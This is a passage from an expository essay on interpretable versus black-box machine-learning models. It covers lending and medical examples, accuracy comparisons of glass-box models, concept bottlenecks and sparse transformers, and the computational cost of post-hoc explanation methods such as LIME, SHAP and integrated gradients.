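A better argument for secrecy is that people would game a model they could read. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score really measures creditworthiness, people who work to raise their scores become better borrowers. This reply is convincing when people raise their scores by paying off debt, but much less so for fraud detection, where a thief who learns which transactions the model flags will avoid them and go on stealing. Many useful predictors are only signs of what the model is meant to predict, and they stop working once people fake them. A designer could leave them out, but the model might then be less accurate.

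Rudin has since partly addressed the commercial objection. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, accept that lenders won't use a readable model if rivals can easily copy it. A rival can submit invented applications, collect the decisions and train its own model on them, and accurate explanations speed this up. To limit this copying, their method, Faithful Defense, gives each applicant a true explanation that applies to as few other people as possible.

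Suppose the lender refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old that it refused him because his income is under $5,000 and he is 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful, because the lender does refuse everyone who fits that description. Neither a rival nor the applicant learns from it how the lender treats older people. He may reasonably reapply at 21 with the same income, and the lender will refuse him again. So a company can keep a glass box secret and still give explanations that are faithful in this technical sense, but a counterfactual about his income from a black box would have helped this applicant more.

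### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that trust in medical AI should rest on evidence that it works, as trust in medicines often does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes as poorly as they do in much of medicine, insisting on readable models even when they are less accurate will hurt patients.

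Doctors may not much mind going without explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the view that they would rather make good use of information from a trusted source than fully understand how the source produced it.

London wants much more evidence than a good score on old data. Regulators would approve a model for a particular task, much as they approve a drug for a particular condition. Developers would test the model on data from varied settings, then run trials with new patients to compare it with ordinary care. Someone would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

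He argues the same about the asthma case: the model was right about who would die under the care that patients actually received, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. This is true, but testing the model for that second use in a trial would have meant sending some asthmatics home. The researchers found the fault without putting anyone at risk, by reading a rule.

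Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a related argument in an article on the "false hope" of current explainable AI in health care. They think that existing methods can describe a model's behaviour in broad terms but can't reliably explain its prediction for one patient, which is what a doctor needs. A heat map might highlight the right patch of lung without showing whether the network had responded to fluid or to a quirk of the scanner. Even a correct account of how the model reached its answer wouldn't show that the answer was right. They want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation, both where the developers built the model and elsewhere.

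Ghassemi also worries that explanations make matters worse. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, her research suggests that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may give doctors misplaced confidence.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that part of this argument also applies to glass boxes. A doctor who reads every term of an EBM still has to work out whether the model's prediction is right.

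In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Knowing what caused an output may not provide either. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also called *Against Interpretability*, she compares a causal explanation to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

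Krishnan's advice is to start with the goal and look for whatever serves it. If a lender wants to know whether its network discriminates, it can compare error rates between groups without knowing how the network reaches its decisions. Reading a glass-box model might even mislead the lender, because a model that doesn't use race as an input can still disadvantage people through features correlated with race. But Krishnan's advice doesn't always lead to testing, because one of the goals is to let people contest decisions, and test results are poor at that. She also doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

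### What test results leave out

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that its network predicts correctly for 92% of borrowers. That doesn't address her complaint if she thinks the lender recorded her debt incorrectly or counted something against her that it shouldn't have. The network may have made an excellent prediction from an inaccurate file. The lender could offer to have an employee review her case, but an employee who doesn't know what drove the score can only redo the assessment from scratch or accept the score. She needs at least a reliable counterfactual, which would tell her what change to her file would have changed the decision.

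Tests also show only how a model performs under the conditions tested. Rudin cites a network that read X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and referred to the type of X-ray machine. This shortcut would have improved the network's results in tests at the same hospitals, but its accuracy could have dropped with new equipment. Rudin thinks that researchers would have noticed the problem with a glass box "or even an explainable model", which supports explaining black boxes. However, Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research showing that explanations can fail to reveal this kind of shortcut.

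A lender can check its network's predictions only for people it lent money to, so its tests leave out the applicants it refused, who have the most reason to complain. Small groups are also hard to test. If the test data include 30 patients with a rare condition and a model is right about all 30, its true error rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%, because a model with that error rate would get all 30 right about one time in 20.

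The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on scanners, forms and staff habits, all of which change. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that a model's opacity matters partly because it can make it harder to ensure that the model works in other settings. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) adds that even a high-quality model can give unacceptable advice if it uses the wrong time horizon or lacks part of the patient's history, and that accuracy figures don't capture this. Post-hoc explanations may not help much. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticises hospitals' reliance on them to restore confidence when conditions shift, because they are unstable and often have little clinical validation.

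London could rightly reply that all this calls for wider testing and continued monitoring. But monitoring reveals a fault only after the model has begun to make mistakes about real people. Someone who reads the model might find the fault before then, if she knows enough to recognise it.

The need for an explanation may also depend on who makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. This distinction matters only if the doctor in charge can tell when the system is wrong.

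### What each side would have to concede

All three positions depend on facts that could turn out against them.

| Position | Evidence that would count against it | What its supporters would have to concede |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most accurate model and explain it afterwards | Glass boxes predict as well on the same task, or the explanations often misdescribe the model | People are running the risk of false explanations for little or no extra accuracy, or the explanations can't be what makes the model acceptable |
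| Trust whichever model does best in tests | Well-tested models keep failing in new conditions because of faults that a reader would have spotted | Someone has to be able to look inside the model, even if that costs some accuracy |
| Use a glass box | Black boxes make far fewer harmful mistakes, or people who can read a model are no better at catching its errors | Some people pay for readability with their health or money, and it has to be worth that for other reasons, such as letting people contest decisions |

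## How much accuracy and effort a glass-box model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that more readable models must be less accurate. For tables of named features, such as credit files and patient records, the evidence mostly supported her until about 2025. The best glass boxes are still nearly as accurate as the tree-based black boxes that long dominated this kind of prediction, but a newer type of black box is now more accurate than both. For images and text, readable designs usually lose more accuracy.

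### Tables of named features

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six models on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Two of them, LightGBM and XGBoost, are black boxes that add up many decision trees, each of which can mix any features. The study scored the models by AUC (area under the curve). If someone picks a borrower who defaulted and a borrower who repaid, both at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for the black boxes and three of the glass boxes:

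| Model | Mean AUC, all 40 datasets | Mean AUC, 24 real-world datasets | Parts to inspect, real-world datasets | Tuning time, all 40 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (glass box) | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 2,278 | 21.1 seconds |
| LightGBM (black box) | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 3,051 | 8.0 seconds |
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 1,674 | 7.8 seconds |
| RuleFit (glass box) | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 133 | 126.4 seconds |
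| IAIML-R (glass box) | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 140 | 7.3 seconds |

EBMs came first overall, but 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and many of those contained patterns in pairs of features, which EBMs can capture. On the real-world data, LightGBM led by 0.0014, which means it would put 14 more out of every 10,000 pairs of borrowers in the right order.

The "parts" are the entries in an EBM's lookup tables, the endpoints of the trees in LightGBM and XGBoost, and the rules or patterns in RuleFit and Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML-R. They aren't equally hard to read, since hundreds of an EBM's entries may form one curve that a person can read at a glance. Still, a lender who wanted about 130 parts instead of 2,278 would lose nearly 0.008 of AUC, over five times the gap between the EBM and LightGBM. On these datasets, making a model short reduced accuracy more than making it additive did.

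Earlier comparisons found much the same. In *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off". This rules out a fixed loss of accuracy from using a readable model, but a particular lender could still lose some.

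Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither method consistently did better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, although this advantage shrank over the years. The review's search ended in November 2024, and most of the networks it covered were basic, so we can't tell from it how glass boxes compare with the best networks now.

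### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, often on huge numbers of synthetic tables, that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The lender would give it past borrowers' files and outcomes and the applicant's file, and it would predict her outcome from those examples. TabPFN is the best-known family of such models.

TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 datasets, ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. A simple tree ensemble with default settings has a rating of 1,000. A model rated d points above another has a chance of

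1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of beating it on a dataset, which comes to about 91% for a lead of 400 points, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) notes. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the standings of 99 entries in autumn 2026, including these:

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 datasets with categories to predict | 13 datasets with quantities to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
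| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

By the formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on about 97%. This EBM entry averages several EBMs with different settings, and a single tuned EBM was rated lower, at 1,220. EBMs do worst at predicting quantities, such as prices, though 13 datasets are too few to measure that gap precisely.

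An Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a large one. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's. On average this was 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. Very roughly, TabPFN-3.5's error is 14% lower than the EBM's, and LightGBM's is 4% lower. For yes-or-no tasks the error is 1 minus the AUC, so where the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM might have 0.904 and TabPFN-3.5 might have 0.914. TabPFN-3.5 wins almost every time, but some users could reasonably give up that much accuracy for a model they can read, although a large lender might find it harder to do so.

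Most of this gap opened in little more than a year. When *TabArena* (2025) published its standings in June 2025, the best entry led LightGBM by only 37 points, and the TabPFN version of the time was behind LightGBM. By autumn 2026 the best entry led LightGBM by 547 points. The two figures are only roughly comparable because ratings depend on which models compete, but the increase is far too large to be explained by that alone.

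The lead may be smaller in practice. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets. Some of these test a model on a later period than its training data, or on groups it has never seen, which is closer to what a lender does when it scores next year's applicants. EBMs aren't on that leaderboard, but TabPFN-3.5's lead over LightGBM is smaller there than on TabArena, at 234 points rather than 430 for predicting categories and 213 rather than 630 for predicting quantities.

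Builders of glass-box models can also use foundation models to choose which feature interactions to include. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted TabPFN to a dataset, hid different combinations of features from it, and recorded which groups of features jointly affected its predictions. They then gave an EBM a term for each of the groups that appeared most often. On small datasets of quantities, an EBM with four such terms had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, compared with 1.63 for TabPFN and 3.30 for XGBoost (lower is better). However, the method can pick groups of three features, and a term for three features can't be shown on a single grid.

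Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, tried to avoid losing accuracy. Their model adds one readable curve per feature to the output of a neural network that uses all the features together, and it matched black boxes in their tests. But whatever the curves can't express goes into the network's term, which nobody can read. The loan applicant's table of points would have an extra row labelled "everything else", which might determine whether she gets the loan.

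### Why accurate glass boxes exist at all

Rudin's explanation for the good results of simple models is the Rashomon set, the set of all models about as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols, if L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in some family F, and θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept, the set is

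{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

If the best model misclassifies 20% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that misclassifies 21% or fewer.

With data about people, the set of models with near-best accuracy is often large. Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one later falls ill, which no model can predict from the file. These unpredictable events set a minimum error for all models, and many quite different models can get close to it.

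Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the argument mathematically in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Imagine a map on which every point is a model, and models that make similar predictions are close together. Suppose every point on the map is within a mile of a readable model. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a circle with a radius of one mile, that circle must contain a readable model, because there is one within a mile of its centre. That model is in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

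A lender usually can't measure the set, but it can try several very different methods. If they all do about equally well, that suggests the set is large and a simple model is worth looking for.

The argument holds only if readable models are well scattered, which may not be true. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on many features acting together. An additive model with terms for only one or two features can't closely approximate such a pattern, however large the Rashomon set is.

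It also matters who chooses θ. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes, so calling two models "about equally accurate" can hide a real difference. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the rest is negligible depends on how the mistakes affect people.

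Finally, the set depends on the best model anyone has found. If tabular foundation models lower the best error from 20% to 18%, a glass box with an error of 20.5% drops out of the set. Illness and bad luck do set a floor on error, but nobody knows exactly where it is, and the results since 2025 suggest that many models were further above it than they seemed.

When a Rashomon set is large, two models in it can be equally accurate overall but disagree about many applicants, so the lender's choice between them may decide who gets a loan. The lender can choose a readable model or a fairer one, but having that choice makes it harder to tell a refused applicant that the data required the decision.

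### What it takes to find one

A good readable model probably exists, but the lender still has to find it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 glass-box methods on 216 real-world datasets, 137 with quantities to predict and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs did best on both types, but their lead was small on the yes-or-no datasets, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities about as well as EBMs.

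Billa and colleagues describe an "interpretability tax" in training time. Optimal sparse decision trees, which are found by searching for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary decision trees. The optimal trees were slightly less accurate, so their only advantage was being smaller. EBMs and other flexible methods needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler ones. Symbolic regression used all the time the researchers allowed.

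Every method in the study counted as a glass box, so the tax only compares readable models with each other. Krishnamoorthy's timings do include black boxes. Training an EBM took 2.3 seconds on average, against 0.4 seconds for LightGBM, and trying out different settings took 21 seconds against 8. Computing time this short costs very little. Even in Billa and colleagues' study, each final training run was limited to five minutes on a single processor core.

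The search for an optimal tree is slow because there are so many trees. Suppose a lender has 100 yes-or-no facts about each borrower and wants a tree that asks three questions on the way to every answer. There are 100 choices for the opening question, 99 for each of the two questions that can follow it, and 98 for each of the four after that:

100 × 99² × 98⁴ ≈ 90 trillion trees

With four questions on each path, the number rises to about 7 × 10²⁹. Numeric features such as debt increase it further, because each possible cutoff (over $10,000, over $11,000) is a separate yes-or-no fact.

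Ordinary tree software avoids the problem by using a greedy method. It picks the best opening question, then the best next question on each side, and never revisits a choice. For the three-question tree, that means checking 100 + 2 × 99 + 4 × 98 = 690 options. But the greedy method can miss patterns that depend on two facts together. Suppose fraud is common when a borrower's home and bank branch are in different regions. Neither "lives in the north" nor "banks in the north" predicts fraud on its own, so the method may never use either question.

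An optimal method has to consider such combinations. It saves time by calculating the lowest error that any completion of a half-built tree could reach. If that error is higher than the error of the best tree found so far, it discards all the completions at once. This often works well, but Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that a closely related problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Rule lists such as those from CORELS have a similar problem because the order of the rules matters. With 1,000 candidate rules there are nearly a billion ordered lists of three, and each further rule multiplies the number by almost 1,000.

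The larger burden is probably people's time. Rudin accepts that a good interpretable model can take considerable computation and expert effort to build. For instance, someone who knew medicine had to check the pneumonia model for faults such as the asthma pattern. A hospital that used LightGBM could skip that work but would risk such faults.

### Images

A photograph has no named features for a glass-box model to use, so in a concept bottleneck model people supply the names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee X-rays. A neural network scored each X-ray on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second, smaller model then predicted the grade from only those ten scores. A doctor who disagreed with the score for bone spurs could change it and see how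 the grade changed.

On the knee task, the model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network. It did worse at telling 200 species of bird apart, with an error rate of 19.9% against the ordinary network's 17.5%. The design also needs training images labelled for every concept. The bird data came with 112 labels, such as wing colour and beak shape. People can inspect only the step from concepts to answer, not how the network decided that a knee had bone spurs.

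Even that readable step can mislead, through a problem called leakage. The network usually gives each concept as a probability, which can contain information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the network scores "red wing" at 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both scores as "red wing", but the final model can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a birdwatcher corrects the 0.91 to 1, she may remove that information and make the prediction worse.

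Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) with only two concepts for handwritten digits: whether a digit was a 4, and whether it was a 5. A model that received the two probabilities could tell whether other digits were odd or even well above chance, although the concepts themselves can't help anyone do that.

Training the two parts together encourages leakage because it rewards the network for anything that improves the final answer. Koh and colleagues also trained the parts separately, with the second learning from people's labels instead of the network's scores. The error on birds rose to 24.0%, so some of the joint version's accuracy may have come from leakage. Another remedy is to round each concept to yes or no, which leaves much less room for hidden information but loses accuracy if the concept list is incomplete.

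Other image models compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored ones, so they can show which training photograph a bird's head resembles. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues reported that this approach lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds. The user can see which photograph the network matched, but two patches that the network counts as similar may not look alike to a person.

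### Language models

Readability has required the largest trade-offs in language models. Chatbots use a type of neural network called a transformer, in which almost every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Each unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to say what any one unit does.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by removing connections during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then deleted as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted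 text equally well.

In one task, the model had to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The researchers could follow every step. Early units detect a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double. A later unit copies that type from the opening mark to the current position, and the model then outputs the matching mark.

The models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary transformer of the same ability. MIT Technology Review reported in November 2025 that they were at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to check by hand, but even in these models the circuits for harder tasks were too large for the researchers to explain completely.

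The penalty is much smaller for a less ambitious design. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave each word several fixed "senses" and made the prediction a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. A Backpack model with 170 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. As in an additive model, a reader can see exactly what each sense contributes to a prediction. But an ordinary transformer sets the weights, so the reader can't see why a sense got the weight it did.

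Later work has looked for ways to get some of the same benefits with less computation. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues took trained transformers with up to a billion weights and removed all but about 0.3% of the connections through which the models pass information between words, without making their predictions of text worse. This avoids training a sparse model from scratch but leaves the rest of the network as dense as before.

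In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that applies the concept bottleneck to text. The model represents the preceding text as a mixture of about 33,000 concepts that people named in advance, about 100,000 that it learned, and a remainder, and it predicts the next word from these. Guide Labs reported that it performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data, so it seems to lose far less ability than weight-sparse transformers do. But people still have to work out what the learned concepts mean, the remainder has no meaning that anyone can name, and the network that decides which concepts are present is a black box.

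## What it costs to explain one prediction of a neural network

A lender that chooses a glass-box model does the work of making it readable while building it, and may lose some accuracy. If the lender keeps a neural network instead, each explanation requires more computation. Most post-hoc methods run the network repeatedly on altered versions of the applicant's file, so the simplest way to measure this computation is to count forward passes, or runs of the network on one input.

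Explaining one prediction of a neural network that estimates the risk of default from 20 features can take from about a hundred forward passes to a hundred million. An additive glass box with the same features and no pair terms would need 20 look-ups, one on each curve, and it already makes those to reach its prediction.

### LIME

LIME runs the network on altered copies of the applicant's file and fits a simple formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. It looks for the coefficients b that minimise

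Σ w(z) × (f(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b₂₀z₂₀)²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's estimate for it and w(z) is its weight. The sum runs over all the copies.

DIANNA and ELI5, two software packages that offer LIME, both run 5,000 forward passes by default, one for each altered copy of the input. Fitting the simple model to the results adds little computation. With 20 features, it takes a few million multiplications, compared with about 500 million for the 5,000 passes through a network with 100,000 weights.

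LIME estimates the 20 coefficients from 5,000 altered copies of the applicant's file, but copies far from the original hardly count. A function converts each copy's distance into a weight, and LIME's documentation lists this function as a setting. SLDS-LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* points out that weighting by distance is not the only option, since an older method instead generates more cases close to the one being explained. According to ELI5's documentation, using more copies takes more time and memory but may give better results.

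### Shapley values

Unlike LIME's coefficients, which don't have to add up to any particular number, the Shapley values of the applicant's features add up to the difference between her estimate and the average estimate. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

To measure what debt contributes, the method compares the network's estimate with and without it. The network needs a number for every input, so debt can't be left blank. The usual solution is to fill in the debts of other borrowers, known as background rows, and average the resulting estimates. Let v(S) be the average estimate when the features in the set S have the applicant's real values and the rest come from background rows. With 100 background rows, computing one value of v takes 100 forward passes.

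Suppose the average estimate is 12%. Filling in only the applicant's debt raises it to 18%, filling in only her time in the job raises it to 15%, and filling in both raises it to 25%. Debt adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 8. Time in the job adds 3 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its value is 5. These are the shares the second lender gave the applicant at the start, assuming that her payment record adds −4 and everything else adds +2, whatever comes before them.

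Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Many of these put the same features before debt, so the formula groups them:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

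Shapley proved that this is the only division with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, two features that always have the same effect get equal shares, a feature that never has an effect gets zero, and if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and all 20 Shapley values use the same subsets. With 100 background rows, computing them takes about 105 million forward passes. This can still be fast for a small network. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Verified SHAP* that existing software took 9 seconds on one graphics processor to do the whole calculation for a German credit dataset with 20 features, using a network with a single hidden layer of eight units.

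Each additional feature doubles the work, and the second lender's network has a couple of hundred features. At the same speed, and with unlimited memory, 30 features would take two and a half hours, 40 would take more than three months and 60 would take 300,000 years.

Computing Shapley values for an additive model takes almost no computation. If the model has no pair terms, filling in the applicant's debt changes her score by the same amount whatever else is known about her, so debt's Shapley value is its own term minus the average of that term over the background rows.

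### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. It computes v(S) for each sampled subset, then fits a formula that gives every feature a fixed number and predicts v(S) by adding up the numbers for the features in S. SHAP, the software library that made the method popular, describes this as a "special weighted linear regression". The weight of a subset is

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

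where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the subsets would return the exact Shapley values. With 20 features, a subset of one has nearly 49,000 times the weight of a subset of ten. Subsets with almost nothing or almost everything filled in give the clearest view of what a single feature does.

According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, the default number of subsets is twice the number of features plus 2,048. For the 20-feature network, that is 2,088 subsets, or one in 500. Evaluating them with 100 background rows takes 208,800 forward passes. The sample is better than one would expect from its size because it can include all 420 subsets with one, two, 18 or 19 features, which matter most. That leaves 1,668 for the sizes in between.

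The number of background rows affects the number of forward passes as much as the number of subsets does. *kernelshap*, a package for the statistics language R, uses 200 background rows by default, which would double the number of passes. A lender could use a single row, perhaps an average borrower, and need only 2,088 passes. But the lender would then be comparing the applicant with only that borrower, and a different choice could give different shares.

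### Integrated gradients

A lender with full access to its network can explain a prediction with much less computation than if it could only feed in inputs and read the outputs. It can compute the gradient, which shows how fast the estimate changes as each feature changes slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for all features at once by working back through the layers from output to input, and takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes.

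The gradient at the applicant's own file can mislead, since the estimate may have levelled off there. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline file x′, moves in a straight line to her real file x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps, which require 50 forward and 50 backward passes, or about as much computation as 100 to 150 forward passes. The number of passes would be the same with 2,000 features.

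The result resembles a Shapley value. Let a represent debt and b time in the job, each running from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the applicant), and suppose the estimate is 12 + 6a + 3b + 4ab. This gives the same 12%, 18%, 15% and 25% as before. Along the straight line, a and b both equal t, so the gradient for debt is 6 + 4t, which averages 8, and the gradient for time in the job is 3 + 4t, which averages 5. These averages match the Shapley values.

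Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always match. If the last term were 4a²b, the four percentages and the Shapley values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give debt 8.7 points and time in the job 4.3. The Shapley calculation uses only the two ends of each feature's range, while integrated gradients also depends on what the network does in between.

That is awkward for features with no intermediate values, such as whether someone owns a home. It also means the lender has to explain the estimate instead of the decision itself. The decision jumps from "approve" to "refuse" at 20% and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero and every feature gets a share of zero.

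### Counterfactual search

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed also follows gradients. Each step makes a small change to the applicant's file and takes one forward and one backward pass. A setting called λ controls how closely the result must match the target. The number of steps is not fixed, but if the search takes 200 steps for each of five values of λ, the total is 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

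Without gradients, the lender can try values one by one. Trying 50 alternative values for each of 20 features takes 1,000 forward passes. Changing two features at a time takes 475,000, because there are 190 pairs of features and 2,500 combinations of values for each pair.

Checking a counterfactual takes only one forward pass. Proving that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because the lender would have to rule out all smaller changes, even those it never tried.

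For the network with 20 features, the methods compare like this:

| Explanation | Work for one applicant |
|---|---|
| Additive glass box, no pair terms | 20 look-ups |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Counterfactual search, 1,000 steps | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 forward passes |
| KernelSHAP, 2,088 subsets and 100 background rows | 208,800 forward passes |
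| Exact Shapley values, 100 background rows | about 105 million forward passes |

The German credit calculation ran nearly 12 million forward passes a second. At that speed, even KernelSHAP would take about 0.02 seconds, so computing time is a poor reason to go without an explanation for a small network with a few dozen features.

### Why exact values are hard for networks and easy for trees

There is probably no way to compute exact Shapley values for neural networks in general without going through all the subsets, because the problem is #P-hard. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many settings of 50 switches make a circuit light a bulb. Anyone can check one setting quickly, but there are 2⁵⁰ of them, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class.

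The difficulty arises because a network can imitate such a circuit. Suppose a network has 50 on-off features and outputs 1 whenever the circuit would light the bulb. We add a master switch as a 51st feature and make the output 0 whenever it is off. We then explain the output for a file with every feature on, using a baseline with every feature off. Each subset of the 50 original features corresponds to one setting of the circuit's switches, and adding the master switch to a subset changes the output only if that setting lights the bulb.

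The master switch's Shapley value is therefore a weighted count of the settings that light the bulb. A fast way to compute this value for every network would also be a fast way to tell whether any setting lights a given circuit's bulb. Repeating the calculation with extra switches would give the number of settings that light it.

This example uses only one background row. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that computing Shapley values remains hard for several kinds of network, even in the simplest version, which uses a single baseline.

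A single decision tree is easy to explain because software can go through its endpoints instead of the subsets of features. Suppose borrowers reach one endpoint if their debt is over 40% of income and they have missed a payment. The applicant's debt is 42% and she has missed no payments, while a background borrower has a debt of 10% and one missed payment. A mix of their data reaches this endpoint only if it has her debt and his payment record. The other 18 features make no difference, so a short formula can cover all 262,144 of their subsets. For a tree with eight endpoints and 100 background rows, the software makes 800 such checks.

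Even for trees, the difficulty of the computation depends on how the method fills in missing features. Mixing the applicant's values with those of a random borrower can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Conditional SHAP instead fills the gaps only from borrowers who match her on the features already known. Marzouk and colleagues' survey lists this version as NP-hard for a single tree when the background is an ordinary dataset, so no known method is fast in every case.

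These results show how quickly computing time can grow in the worst case as features are added. The lender's network may not resemble a circuit of switches, and if it computed a weighted sum, its Shapley values would be as easy to compute as those of an additive model. The results apply to exact values and don't show that estimates are poor. Even the exact calculation took only 9 seconds for a network with 20 features.

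### Verified SHAP

Boetius and colleagues take advantage of ordinary networks being easier to explain than the worst case. Their algorithm, Verified SHAP, computes a range that is certain to contain each Shapley value, then narrows it.

It begins with all the subsets in one group and calculates the lowest and highest output the network could give for any of them by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if a and b each lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2a − 3b + 1 must give a result between −2 and 3. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on up to the output. The version used in the main experiments passes straight-line limits through the network instead, which usually gives narrower ranges.

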